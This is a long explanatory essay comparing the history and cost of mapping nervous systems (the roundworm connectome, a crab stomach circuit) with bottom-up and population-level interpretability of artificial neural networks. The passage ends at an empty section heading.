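# What the cost of mapping brains suggests about reverse-engineering neural networks

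## What a connectome is, and why its cost is compared with interpretability

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in part of one, and of the synapses between them. Biologists have been making these maps since the 1970s, first of a millimetre-long roundworm and later of the fruit fly and of small pieces of mouse and human brain. More recently, AI researchers have taken up a job that looks similar, called interpretability. They try to work out how the parts of a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produce its behaviour. Because the brain maps came first and their costs are partly on record, some writers treat them as a guide to what reverse-engineering a neural network will cost and what it will achieve.

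### How biologists make a connectome

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends out its own signal along another branching fibre, the axon. The signal crosses from one cell to the next at a synapse. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe these connections as a relay from sensation to muscle, in which a single neuron may have thousands of partners, many far away. The fibres are too fine for an ordinary light microscope to resolve, so most connectomes are made using electron microscopes.

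To map a brain, technicians preserve a dead animal's tissue with chemicals so that it keeps its structure, then take out the brain and cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice. Some laboratories instead photograph the face of a solid block, shave off the top layer, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Both methods produce a stack of images in which each neuron appears as a small outline that shifts, branches and thins from one image to the next.

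In the next step, segmentation, software follows each neuron's outline through the stack and marks the synapses. In the first worm project, people did the tracing by hand, and about three hundred neurons took a decade. Deep learning now does most of the tracing, but it may split one neuron into two or merge two neighbours. People or other software then correct these errors, which is called proofreading. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still count proofreading as an important bottleneck, especially for mammalian neurons, which are large and complicated in shape. Finally, researchers, or classifiers they have trained, sort the neurons into cell types by shape and connections. Jain and Lichtman say the fruit fly may have more than a thousand types.

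Electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the other side of a synapse, or which ion channels determine how easily a cell fires. The finished map may therefore show that one neuron contacts another without showing how the second will respond. It also omits neuromodulators, signalling molecules such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons and synapses behave, often without visibly changing the wiring. Since the animal is dead, any record of activity has to come from separate work on living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that datasets with both structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare.

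### Weights, activations and a map that comes with the model

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, a function that turns negative totals into zero, and b equal to zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a total of −2, so the activation is 0. The weights of a trained network are fixed connection strengths, but its activations, the values its units take, depend on the input.

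A large language model has billions of weights, and its developer has every one of them in a file, because the model cannot run without them. The developer therefore holds the equivalent of a complete wiring diagram before anyone tries to interpret anything. (So does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. A customer who can only send it questions does not.)

An artificial network's weights are more informative than a connectome. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) points out that knowing which neurons connect reveals only which weights are not zero, not the sign or strength of each connection. In an artificial network, researchers can read both directly. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who admits to knowing little about neuroscience, listed other advantages in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every unit's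 response to millions of inputs without noise, and can switch off any unit or set it to a chosen value. Researchers at different institutions can also study exactly the same network, whereas a laboratory animal's neurons are lost when it dies.

The file doesn't include any description of what the numbers are for. Voss and colleagues compare it to a compiled computer program, in which every instruction is visible but the variables have no names. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that some units can be named and why others are hard to name. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, it identified a unit that detects cars, whose weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts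 of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Researchers therefore often prefer to work with features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something identifiable and may not match single units.

### Two ways to study a network

Bottom-up interpretability, which its practitioners usually call mechanistic interpretability, explains a network by identifying its components and connections and building up to its behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as breaking the computation down into something like pseudocode, a program sketched in ordinary words. A typical unit of work is the circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes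 that the field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without one, it is hard to say when a bottom-up project has finished.

In a small example from OpenAI, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could decide whether a piece of text in the code should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals, one for whether a quotation mark is present and one for which kind it is. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening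 mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines the matching closing mark. The model still did the task when the team froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit's nodes.

However, these models are unusual. Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. The smallest circuits for the same kind of task were roughly 16 times larger in ordinary models of comparable quality. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of single weights in sparse models can be explained, which is not true of dense models.

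The population-level approach, which AI researchers also call top-down, explains, reads or changes a system through patterns of activity across many units, without tracing their connections. *Representation Engineering* (2023) gave the approach its usual name in AI and contrasts its focus on representations with mechanistic work's focus on neurons and circuits. Neuroscience has the same division. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a "Sherringtonian" view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, which emphasises specific neurons in specific circuits, and a "Hopfieldian" view, after the physicist John Hopfield, which looks at the space of activity patterns and has displaced the older Sherringtonian view in much of the field.

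*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) offers an example about as small as the quotation-mark circuit. The study collected pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic responses for Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with 28 layers, and used a second model to score how strongly each response showed the trait. For each response it averaged the activations at a given layer over all the words. The "persona vector" is then the mean difference between the two sets:

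x = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

where Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the averaged activations for the altruistic and non-altruistic response in pair i, and S is the set of pairs that the scoring separated cleanly. The result points from less altruistic activity to more. A researcher can measure how far new activity lies along it, or add some of it while the model runs and so push the behaviour that way. At no stage does anyone learn which weights produce the pattern. Nor does the ability to read a property from activity prove that the system uses it, a worry that *Multilevel Interpretability* reports from the study of brains.

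### The argument from precedent

The argument is that complete maps of nervous systems took decades and large sums of money but delivered only a limited understanding of how those systems work, so complete bottom-up maps of artificial networks may be a poor investment compared with population-level methods.

Published versions tend to contain only part of this argument. Seol's *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the worm's connectome and a fully mapped microprocessor to argue that a wiring diagram does not reveal what a system computes, and extends the lesson to language models. But Seol counts probes, small classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations, among the methods that fail, and recommends building models from structurally different modules instead. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*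 (2025) does recommend shifting investment from mechanistic work to representation engineering, but it argues from interpretability's disappointing record and from complex systems such as the weather, which scientists study from the top down, rather than from connectomes.

### Guidance, prediction, explanation

Whether a map "delivered understanding" depends on what we expect from it. We can distinguish three expectations using an imaginary circuit of five neurons in an animal that crawls toward light. Neuron A fires in response to light and neuron B in response to touch. A connects to C, and C connects to E, which drives the muscles. B connects to D, and D connects to C. The wiring diagram shows only these four connections.

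Guidance means that the map helps biologists choose experiments. A biologist studying how touch affects crawling can see that the only route from B to the muscles runs through D, so she silences D first. She can also rule out the possibility that light changes D's firing through this circuit, because no path leads from A to D. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) generalizes this second use by examining which computations a network of a given shape cannot perform, whatever the properties of its neurons.

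Prediction means using the map, plus whatever else the modeller has to add, to forecast results that were not used in fitting. The four arrows do not show whether D excites or inhibits C. Touch stops the crawling if D inhibits C, but may start it in the dark if D excites C. A modeller would have to take measurements, such as 20 spikes per second in E under light and 2 under light with touch, and adjust the connection strengths to fit them. The result is a connectome-constrained model, a simulation whose connections come from a connectome and whose unknown parameters are assumed or fitted. The model should then forecast that silencing D returns E to about 20 spikes per second under light with touch, and only this forecast tests the model, because the first two measurements were used to fit it.

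Artificial networks allow the same kind of test. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the circuit implied that the model would fail on long lists. Both that model and ordinary dense models of similar ability did fail on them.

An explanation is a short account of the computation, and it has to hold up under perturbation, which means switching a component on, off or to another value to see what changes. For the five neurons, the account might be that the animal crawls toward light unless something touches it, because D blocks C. If that is right, forcing D to fire in the light should stop the animal even when nothing touches it. If touch still stops the animal after the biologist silences D, the account is wrong or incomplete.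 Perhaps a neuromodulator reaches C without passing through any synapse on the map.

Some researchers would drop the demand for a short account. Jain and Lichtman propose defining understanding as the ability to simulate a circuit's activity, to predict what silencing a neuron or cutting a connection will do, and to generate realistic artificial connectomes. They argue that evolution has left brains full of tweaks and kludges that no model simple enough for a person to read can capture. An accurate simulation that nobody can summarise would count as understanding by their definition, but not by the explanation test. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), by contrast, objects that many studies of AI models stop once they have located a component with a causal effect. In the imaginary animal, that would amount to reporting that D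 matters for stopping without saying what D does to C.

*FlyHack* (2026) examined flyvis, a connectome-constrained model of fly vision, and found that the circuits meeting the paper's criterion varied with how the analyst represented a circuit and which of several trained versions of the model she examined. The wiring guided the analysis by making rival claims about mechanism concrete enough to test, but it did not single out one of them.

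### The price of a map and the price of understanding it

In the argument from precedent, "cost" covers both the cost of obtaining a map and the cost of understanding what it shows. Obtaining a map requires microscopes, storage, computing and proofreaders' time. For brains, this cost has fallen steeply, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Understanding the map requires recordings, perturbation experiments, simulations and researchers' time. Cheaper maps do not automatically make this work cheaper, and the same report lists inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

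For an artificial network, the first cost is close to zero once training is over, so nearly all the spending goes to the second. That includes the search for features, since the weights are complete without it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) made this point before most of today's interpretability research existed. It asked how neuroscientists would extract understanding from the data if they fully succeeded in measuring a circuit's connections, activity and plasticity. It observed that researchers could already run virtually any experiment on artificial networks, yet still had neither a meaningful understanding of them nor a suitable benchmark for one. Gao and colleagues give one of the few estimates of the second cost. Interpreting each circuit by hand took them roughly a researcher-day, in models built to be readable and on tasks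 they had picked because they looked simple.

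## The roundworm: forty years with a complete map

Biologists made the first map of a whole nervous system, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, between 1969 and 1984, and they are still working out what it shows. The worm is transparent and about a millimetre long, and its hermaphrodite form has exactly 302 neurons. Sydney Brenner, a biologist at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, chose it in the 1960s after searching the zoological literature for an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to describe synapse by synapse.

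As Emmons (2015) recounts in *The beginning of connectomics*, Brenner wanted to know the normal structure of the worm's nervous system so that he could collect mutants that moved strangely and look for what had changed. Knowing the structure would also divide the problem into how genes build the nervous system and how the nervous system produces behaviour. He did not expect the wiring to explain behaviour by itself.

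### Fifteen years of tracing

Brenner thought a computer could do the tracing. In 1969 he hired John White, a new physics graduate who had taught himself electronics, and the laboratory bought a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. The group had to write an operating system, a text editor and graphics drivers for it before they could start on the tracing software. They also built a tablet onto which they projected the micrographs one at a time. A person could trace each cell's outline on the tablet, and the computer could stack the outlines into a three-dimensional shape. The system eventually ran, and White described it in his doctoral thesis, but it never worked well enough to handle even the worm's small nervous system.

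White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, therefore did the job by hand. Southgate printed the micrographs on 12-by-16-inch glossy paper, and they marked each neuron with the same coloured number from print to print. When two numbers turned out to mark branches of the same cell, they had to erase one wherever it appeared and write in the other. No single series of slices covered the whole animal, so they combined several worms, joining the series in overlapping regions where the cells and connections looked nearly the same. The finished diagram contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass electrical signals directly between cells. The map cost about $5 million at the price per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate.

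White, Southgate, Brenner and their colleague Nichol Thomson published the map in 1986. The manuscript ran to 450 pages, mostly drawings and lists of synaptic partners for each type of neuron, of which the editor said "few will read the detail". Biologists later learned to make neurons glow in living worms, and when they used this to check the drawings, they found only one error.

The map was not quite complete, though. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney and colleagues, 2011) pointed to a major gap in the wiring of the ventral cord, the bundle of nerves that drives crawling. Earlier attempts at a whole diagram had filled the gap by assuming that several traced neurons were typical of the rest. Emmons's laboratory finished mapping the male's tail in 2012. That took two years once the software was ready, and the mating circuits there nearly doubled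 the number of synapses in the nervous system. Cook and colleagues published whole-animal maps of both sexes in 2019, and Witvliet and colleagues added more worms in 2021. According to *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, biologists also want such maps to learn how wiring changes as a worm develops and how much it differs between individuals.

### The touch circuit

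In the ventral cord, the shapes of the neurons suggested much about their roles. One set of motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles, looked suited to forward crawling, and another set, which pointed the opposite way, looked suited to backward crawling. Inhibitory cells could reinforce the worm's wave-like motion, and "command" interneurons, cells that link other neurons, seemed able to set the direction. White, John Sulston and Martin Chalfie killed the different classes of cells with a laser and confirmed these roles.

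Chalfie and Sulston then traced a whole response from skin to muscle. A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. Several neurons just under the skin contained unusually large microtubules (structural fibres inside the cell), which made them candidates for touch sensors. After the two researchers killed these neurons, the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. In the diagram, the touch cells in the head connected to the circuit for backward movement and those in the tail to the circuit for forward movement, consistent with the behaviour.

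The interneurons between the touch cells and the muscles were harder to work out. Chalfie combined the diagram with earlier evidence and predicted that one set served backward movement and another served forward movement. Destroying the first set should therefore stop a worm from retreating when touched on the head, and destroying the second should stop it from moving off when touched on the tail. He destroyed the cells with a laser and the results confirmed his predictions, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. Without the map, he told the magazine, "we simply would not have known which cells were connected to which."

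Worms with a defect in the gene *unc-4* later provided an unplanned test of Chalfie's account of the circuit. They swim forward normally but curl up instead of reversing when touched on the head. White found that some of their motor neurons for backward movement received input from the forward command cells instead of the usual backward ones, which is roughly the fault one would expect if Chalfie's account were right.

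For this one reflex, then, the map met all three expectations. Biologists used it to choose which cells to destroy and to predict the result. Their short account of the reflex held up both in the laser experiments and in a case of natural miswiring.

The wiring diagrams were less helpful for explaining other behaviours, such as finding food, remembering the temperature and saltiness of places where the worm last ate, avoiding noxious chemicals and looking for mates. Most of these depend on the nerve ring, a dense band of fibres in the head, where Emmons reports that no clear circuits were apparent in the diagrams. The neurons have so many cross-connections that nearly any of them can be reached from nearly any other in a few steps. A wiring diagram is most useful to an experimenter when it rules routes out, and in the nerve ring it rules out very few. The behaviour is also partly random.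 A worm following a chemical trail alternates between runs and turns, and worsening conditions make turns more frequent but don't determine when each one happens. The diagram doesn't show where these probabilities come from.

### The dispute of 2012

In 2012 Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, debated the value of connectomes with Sebastian Seung, then the best-known advocate of mapping much larger brains. Movshon argued that the worm's map had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm: "that connectome by itself has not explained anything." He said the map had given researchers a basis for many elegant experiments, but they still had no comprehensive model of how the nervous system produces behaviour.

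Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, told Scientific American that much of what biologists knew about its rapid behaviours they had learned "through and with the connectome". Her group looked at the diagrams for every experiment and used them to form hypotheses. Oliver Hobert, another longtime worm researcher, compared the connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving. He still credited it with "wonderful testable hypotheses" about how circuits work. Shawn Xu, who also studies the worm, said that nearly every study of its behaviour had benefited from the connectome. His own laboratory had identified four neurons that respond to light, even though the worm lives in darkness.

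Most of this is compatible with what Movshon said. He accepted that the map guided research but denied that it explained anything, and his critics were mainly defending its use as a guide. The touch circuit does count against the sweeping version of his claim, unless "by itself" excludes any explanation that also needed laser experiments. Hardly any map of anything could meet that standard. The two sides disagreed less about funding than the quotations suggest, because Bargmann also opposed a crash programme to map larger brains: "We are not quite good enough at reading them." Nobody could compare these results with forty years of worm research done without the map. Chalfie's remark about his interneurons is probably the closest thing to such a comparison.

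### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

For a long time biologists had few ways to check the diagram against the signals that pass through it. In larger invertebrates they push fine electrodes into neurons, but the worm's neurons are so small that this became possible only recently and remains difficult. Researchers can now avoid the problem by using genetic methods to breed worms whose neurons glow when calcium levels rise inside them, a sign of activity, and worms whose neurons switch on under light.

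In 2021 a colour-coding system called NeuroPAL let researchers tell which glowing neuron was which. They could then compare whole-brain recordings with the connectome, and they found no correlation, according to *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a report from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Some in the field refused to believe it, but an independent team replicated the finding the next year. But the comparison covered only neurons that happened to be active, and the fact that two neurons' activity rises and falls together does not show whether either one drives the other.

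Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, dealt with this by stimulating the neurons directly. They held each worm still, switched on a single neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, recorded activity in the rest of the head, and moved to another neuron 30 seconds later. They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting A-to-B separately from B-to-A.

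The team called a pair of neurons "functionally connected" if stimulating the first changed the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical threshold. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed. Many of the other 94% fit neither category, because the team called a pair "functionally non-connected" only if it passed a separate test.

Some of the results matched the wiring. Neurons joined by a direct synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest wired route between two neurons got longer. One interneuron, AVJ, excited another, AVD, to which it has both chemical and electrical synapses. AVD is active when a stimulus makes the worm back away, so the atlas and the wiring both suggest that AVJ plays a part in backward movement, which biologists had not previously assigned to it.

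But a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse turned out to be functionally non-connected. For a fairer comparison, the team simulated signals traveling along every route in the connectome, including indirect ones. They based connection strengths on the wiring data, estimated each connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression, and used common assumptions for the rest. Pairs with strong simulated responses did tend to respond more strongly in real worms. Across all pairs, though, the match was very poor. R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have done better. The team then used a computer to find the best-fitting strengths and signs, without adding any connections to the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

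### Signals that bypass the synapses

One reason for the mismatch is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release molecules, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the fluid between cells until they reach a neuron with the right receptor. Electron micrographs don't show which neurons have those receptors.

When Randi and colleagues stimulated a neuron called RID, many neurons responded, even though RID has few outgoing synapses and all of them are weak. According to the simulation, three of the neuron types that responded should have stayed quiet. The shortest wired routes from RID to these types take two or three steps and depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides.

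The team then searched the atlas for pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but functionally non-connected in the mutants. They found 53 pairs that may communicate without synapses, about 4% of the functional connections. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as the others, which was surprising because biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow adjusters of a neuron's excitability. Randi and colleagues regard 53 as a lower limit because the search would miss pairs that communicate both through synapses and through drifting molecules.

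Missing neuropeptides can explain at most part of the gap. In the mutants with impaired neuropeptide signalling, responses matched the wiring somewhat better, but still poorly. The rest of the gap could come from unknown synaptic strengths, wrong assumptions in the simulation or differences between worms. Responses also varied in size, timing and even sign from one trial to the next. The engineered worms were not quite normal either, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for ordinary ones.

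In a separate test, the atlas was better than the connectome at predicting which neurons' activity would rise and fall together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the wiring-based simulation did fairly poorly, and a simulation built from the measured responses came closest.

### A better model from the same wiring

This looks like a bad result for the connectome, but the same laboratory soon qualified it. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow built a model in which the activity of all neurons at one moment determines their activity at the next:

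x(t + 1) = A x(t) + stimulation + noise

Here x(t) is the list of activities at time t, and A is a table of connection strengths. The researchers allowed nonzero entries in A only where the connectome has a synapse, then fitted those entries to recordings from the stimulation experiments. Suppose neuron 1 connects to neuron 2 with strength 0.5, neuron 2 connects to neuron 3 with strength 0.4, and no synapse joins 1 to 3. Raising neuron 1's activity by one unit raises neuron 2's by 0.5 a step later and neuron 3's by 0.2 a step after that. The model can therefore account for a response between neurons that have no synapse between them.

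The researchers tested the model on worms left out of the fitting. It predicted the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as those responses could be reproduced. When they shuffled the connectome, keeping the same number of connections but putting them in the wrong places, the model did much worse. This control suggests that the model's accuracy depended partly on the actual pattern of wiring, and not just on the flexibility of having many adjustable numbers. Adding connections that the map lacks did not help.

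The 92% is a share of what was reproducible, which may be modest given how much responses vary between worms. Creamer told The Transmitter that this variability could also hide some of the signalling outside synapses, which might be very important for particular pairs of neurons even if it accounts for little of the total. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, saw evidence of a causal link between the wiring and the activity, but added that the model captures where the causality comes from without making it clear to people. He suggested testing the model on a part of the worm that biologists understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

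In a companion study, Leifer's group divided the worm's neurons into modules twice, once by their physical connections and once by how they responded to stimulation. The Transmitter reports that the two sets of modules did not overlap across most of the brain. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has a nearly separate set of neurons. The most heavily wired neurons were also mostly not the most influential ones. *Network architecture of neural signaling in C. elegans*, a conference abstract apparently on the same work, reports that the coarsest division by signalling has six modules, which do not match the anatomical ones. A researcher who assumed that the clusters and hubs in the wiring diagram were the functional units would therefore usually be wrong, even though a model fitted to the same diagram can forecast individual responses.

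Hubs in the wiring still matter, however. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites an experiment in which inhibiting several hubs at once disrupted the pattern of correlated activity across the brain. But the paper describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### Attempts to simulate the worm

A working simulation would be an obvious way to show that the map is enough, and people have been trying to build one since the 1990s. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher working on such a simulation, describes these attempts. Two teams published ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither got going. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head and did little else. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real connections, so it used machine learning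 to find values that made the virtual worm respond correctly. Because the model was tuned to give the right response, that response is poor evidence that the real worm uses the same mechanism.

OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2010–11, aimed to simulate a complete and realistic worm. It published a series of papers and models, but according to Asterisk, a lack of data has kept it from making substantial progress toward a scientific whole-brain simulation in the past ten years. At MIT, David Dalrymple started a parallel project, Nemaload, to collect that data by stimulating the neurons of living worms with light thousands of times. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012. His plan was sensible and resembles what Randi and colleagues did a decade later, but the tools were not ready.

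Narrower models have done better. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations with the worm's connectome and a virtual body now reproduce specific behaviours. One model from 2024 covers 136 of the 302 neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons involved in crawling. Without stimulation, these simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that earlier work also found in the worm's network. None of these models simulates a whole worm that would react to an arbitrary poke or smell as a live one does.

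### What the map leaves out

Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, credit OpenWorm for its models of the body and muscles and conclude that data was "the limiting factor all along". They think the missing piece is an input-output function for every neuron, a rule that gives the neuron's activity from the recent activity of all the cells that influence it, whether through synapses or not. Watching behaviour cannot supply these rules, because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. They also consider existing stimulation experiments insufficient, because these measure only the average, roughly proportional effect of one neuron on another, and two neurons may have a joint effect that neither has alone.

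They propose stimulating random combinations of neurons. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that a typical worm has about two such neurons, and then flash the whole animal while recording everything. The 10 to 15% of worms with no responsive neurons would serve as controls. They estimate that this would take about 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, for instance ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated set-up could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so in theory the work would take less than two years. They admit that the estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated the neurons are. Their target also leaves out learning, which takes longer than their experiments would last.

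In 2025, Edward Boyden and colleagues argued in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that the existing data sets on the worm's wiring, genes and activity are impressive but too small for a whole-worm model, and that they come from different worms. They want to record and stimulate the neurons of a living worm and then map the wiring and molecules of that same worm. They would test the resulting model with new interventions, such as deleting an ion channel from both the model and a real worm and comparing the results.

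Haspel and colleagues hope that enough such worms would let biologists work out a neuron's input-output function from a map with molecular labels. If that worked, labelled maps might be enough for larger brains, where nobody can stimulate every neuron. Past forecasts about this worm are a reason for caution.

### How the worm does on the three tests

The worm's map has clearly helped guide research. The people who use it say so, and specific discoveries support them. The map narrows the choices much more in the ventral cord than in the nerve ring.

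How well the wiring predicts neural activity depends on what researchers add to it. Standard assumptions were not enough to forecast how signals spread through the head. With recordings from stimulated worms, they could forecast much of the reproducible response in new worms, and the shuffled control shows that the wiring contributed. But the worms were held still on a slide, and the forecasts covered only the effects of one neuron at a time.

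Researchers have used the map to explain the touch response and the crawling circuit well, but they have no comparable explanation of the head as a whole. Creamer's model does not fill this gap, because it gives a table of fitted connection strengths rather than a short account of what the neurons compute. It does come closer to what Jain and Lichtman mean by understanding.

The forty years are also a poor measure of how much work it takes to understand a map. Emmons attributes much of the delay to enormous gaps in what biologists knew about genes and cells, which they had to fill before they could use the diagram fully. Methods for switching on identified neurons across the whole head came even later, and within a few years of getting them, one laboratory had both the atlas and a model that predicted much of it. Counting all the years since 1986 against bottom-up mapping therefore includes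 a long wait for tools. The wait is only part of the explanation, though, since biologists now have those tools and still cannot say in a few sentences how the worm's head decides what to do.

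## The crab's stomach circuit and a microprocessor: why a complete map can leave function open

A wiring diagram may fail to explain a nervous system because it leaves out facts that matter, or because nobody knows how to analyse the facts it contains. Both problems occur in the worm, but two other systems make it possible to separate them. The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters has about 30 neurons, and biologists know both its wiring and much of what the wiring leaves out. A microprocessor from the 1970s has 3,510 transistors, and researchers could look up the state of every one at any moment.

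### Two rhythms from about thirty neurons

Crabs and lobsters chew their food with teeth in the stomach, where other muscles pump and filter the chewed food. A cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion times both movements. It has 25 to 30 neurons depending on the species, according to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, and its circuits keep working much as they do in the animal after researchers remove the nervous system and place it in saline. *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* reports 26 or 27 neurons of 14 types in the crab *Cancer borealis*.

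The pumping movement follows the pyloric rhythm, which runs continuously and repeats about once a second. The chewing movement follows the gastric mill rhythm, which takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle and starts only when neurons in other ganglia trigger it, as *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes.

Biologists can explain the pyloric rhythm briefly. One neuron called AB and two called PD, joined by electrical synapses, act as a pacemaker and fire in regular bursts. Each burst inhibits the other neurons in the circuit, one LP and several PYs. When the burst ends, these neurons recover and fire on the rebound, LP before PY. LP recovers sooner partly because AB and PD use different transmitters. LP receives mostly AB's inhibition, which wears off quickly, while the PYs receive mostly PD's, which wears off slowly.

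### One neuron that changes rhythm

The wiring also seems to show which neurons belong to which rhythm, but a neuromodulator can change that. In *Cancer borealis*, a neuron called LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because electrical synapses connect it to the pacemaker. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) examines the effect of a neuropeptide called Gly¹-SIFamide on the ganglion. In the animal, MCN5, a neuron from another ganglion, releases this peptide and also inhibits the LP neuron. The researchers imitated MCN5 by adding the peptide to the saline and silencing LP, since the peptide alone would have excited LP.

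LPG then took part in both rhythms, alternating between long, slow bursts in time with the chewing and short, fast bursts in time with the pumping. It needed no new synapses to do this. A biologist with a perfect wiring diagram of the ganglion could explain LPG's usual behaviour from its electrical synapses, but she could not tell from the diagram that LPG had a second mode or when it would switch to it. As in the worm, she would also need to know which neurons have receptors for the peptide and whether the peptide is present at that moment.

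### Twenty million versions of a circuit

Most wiring diagrams also leave out how strong each connection is and how easily each neuron fires. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set these values to get a working pyloric rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit with three model neurons: one for the whole pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PYs. Seven synapses connected them. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, from 0 nanosiemens (no synapse at all) to 100, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed while the input lasts. The three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. The team also chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved plausibly for isolated neurons of their kind. Then they ran every combination:

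5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

The 5⁴ covers the four synapses with five options each, the 6³ covers the three synapses onto PY, which have six options each, and the bracket covers the choice of neurons. Running and sorting all these circuits took several months on a cluster of processors.

About 20% of the models, or 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including its period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 models, or 2.2% of the total, every feature fell within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters.

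The settings matter, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed, but the successful models had very little in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every available strength, including zero, so two circuits with the same rhythm might not even have the same wiring diagram. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful models. Experiments had already found this synapse to be weak in the real circuit. Tightening the requirements made little difference. When Prinz and colleagues picked one model of medium speed and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 features, they found a group of 633, in which most synapses still ranged from zero to the maximum.

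Models with the same synapses could also behave differently. Five of the models had identical synaptic strengths and differed only in their neurons. One produced the correct rhythm. In another, LP fired continuously while the other neurons stayed silent. The remaining three had irregular bursts, a PY that fired only on every second cycle, or LP and PY firing in the wrong order. A map that recorded the exact strength of every synapse, which no connectome yet does, would be the same for all five.

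### The same output from different settings

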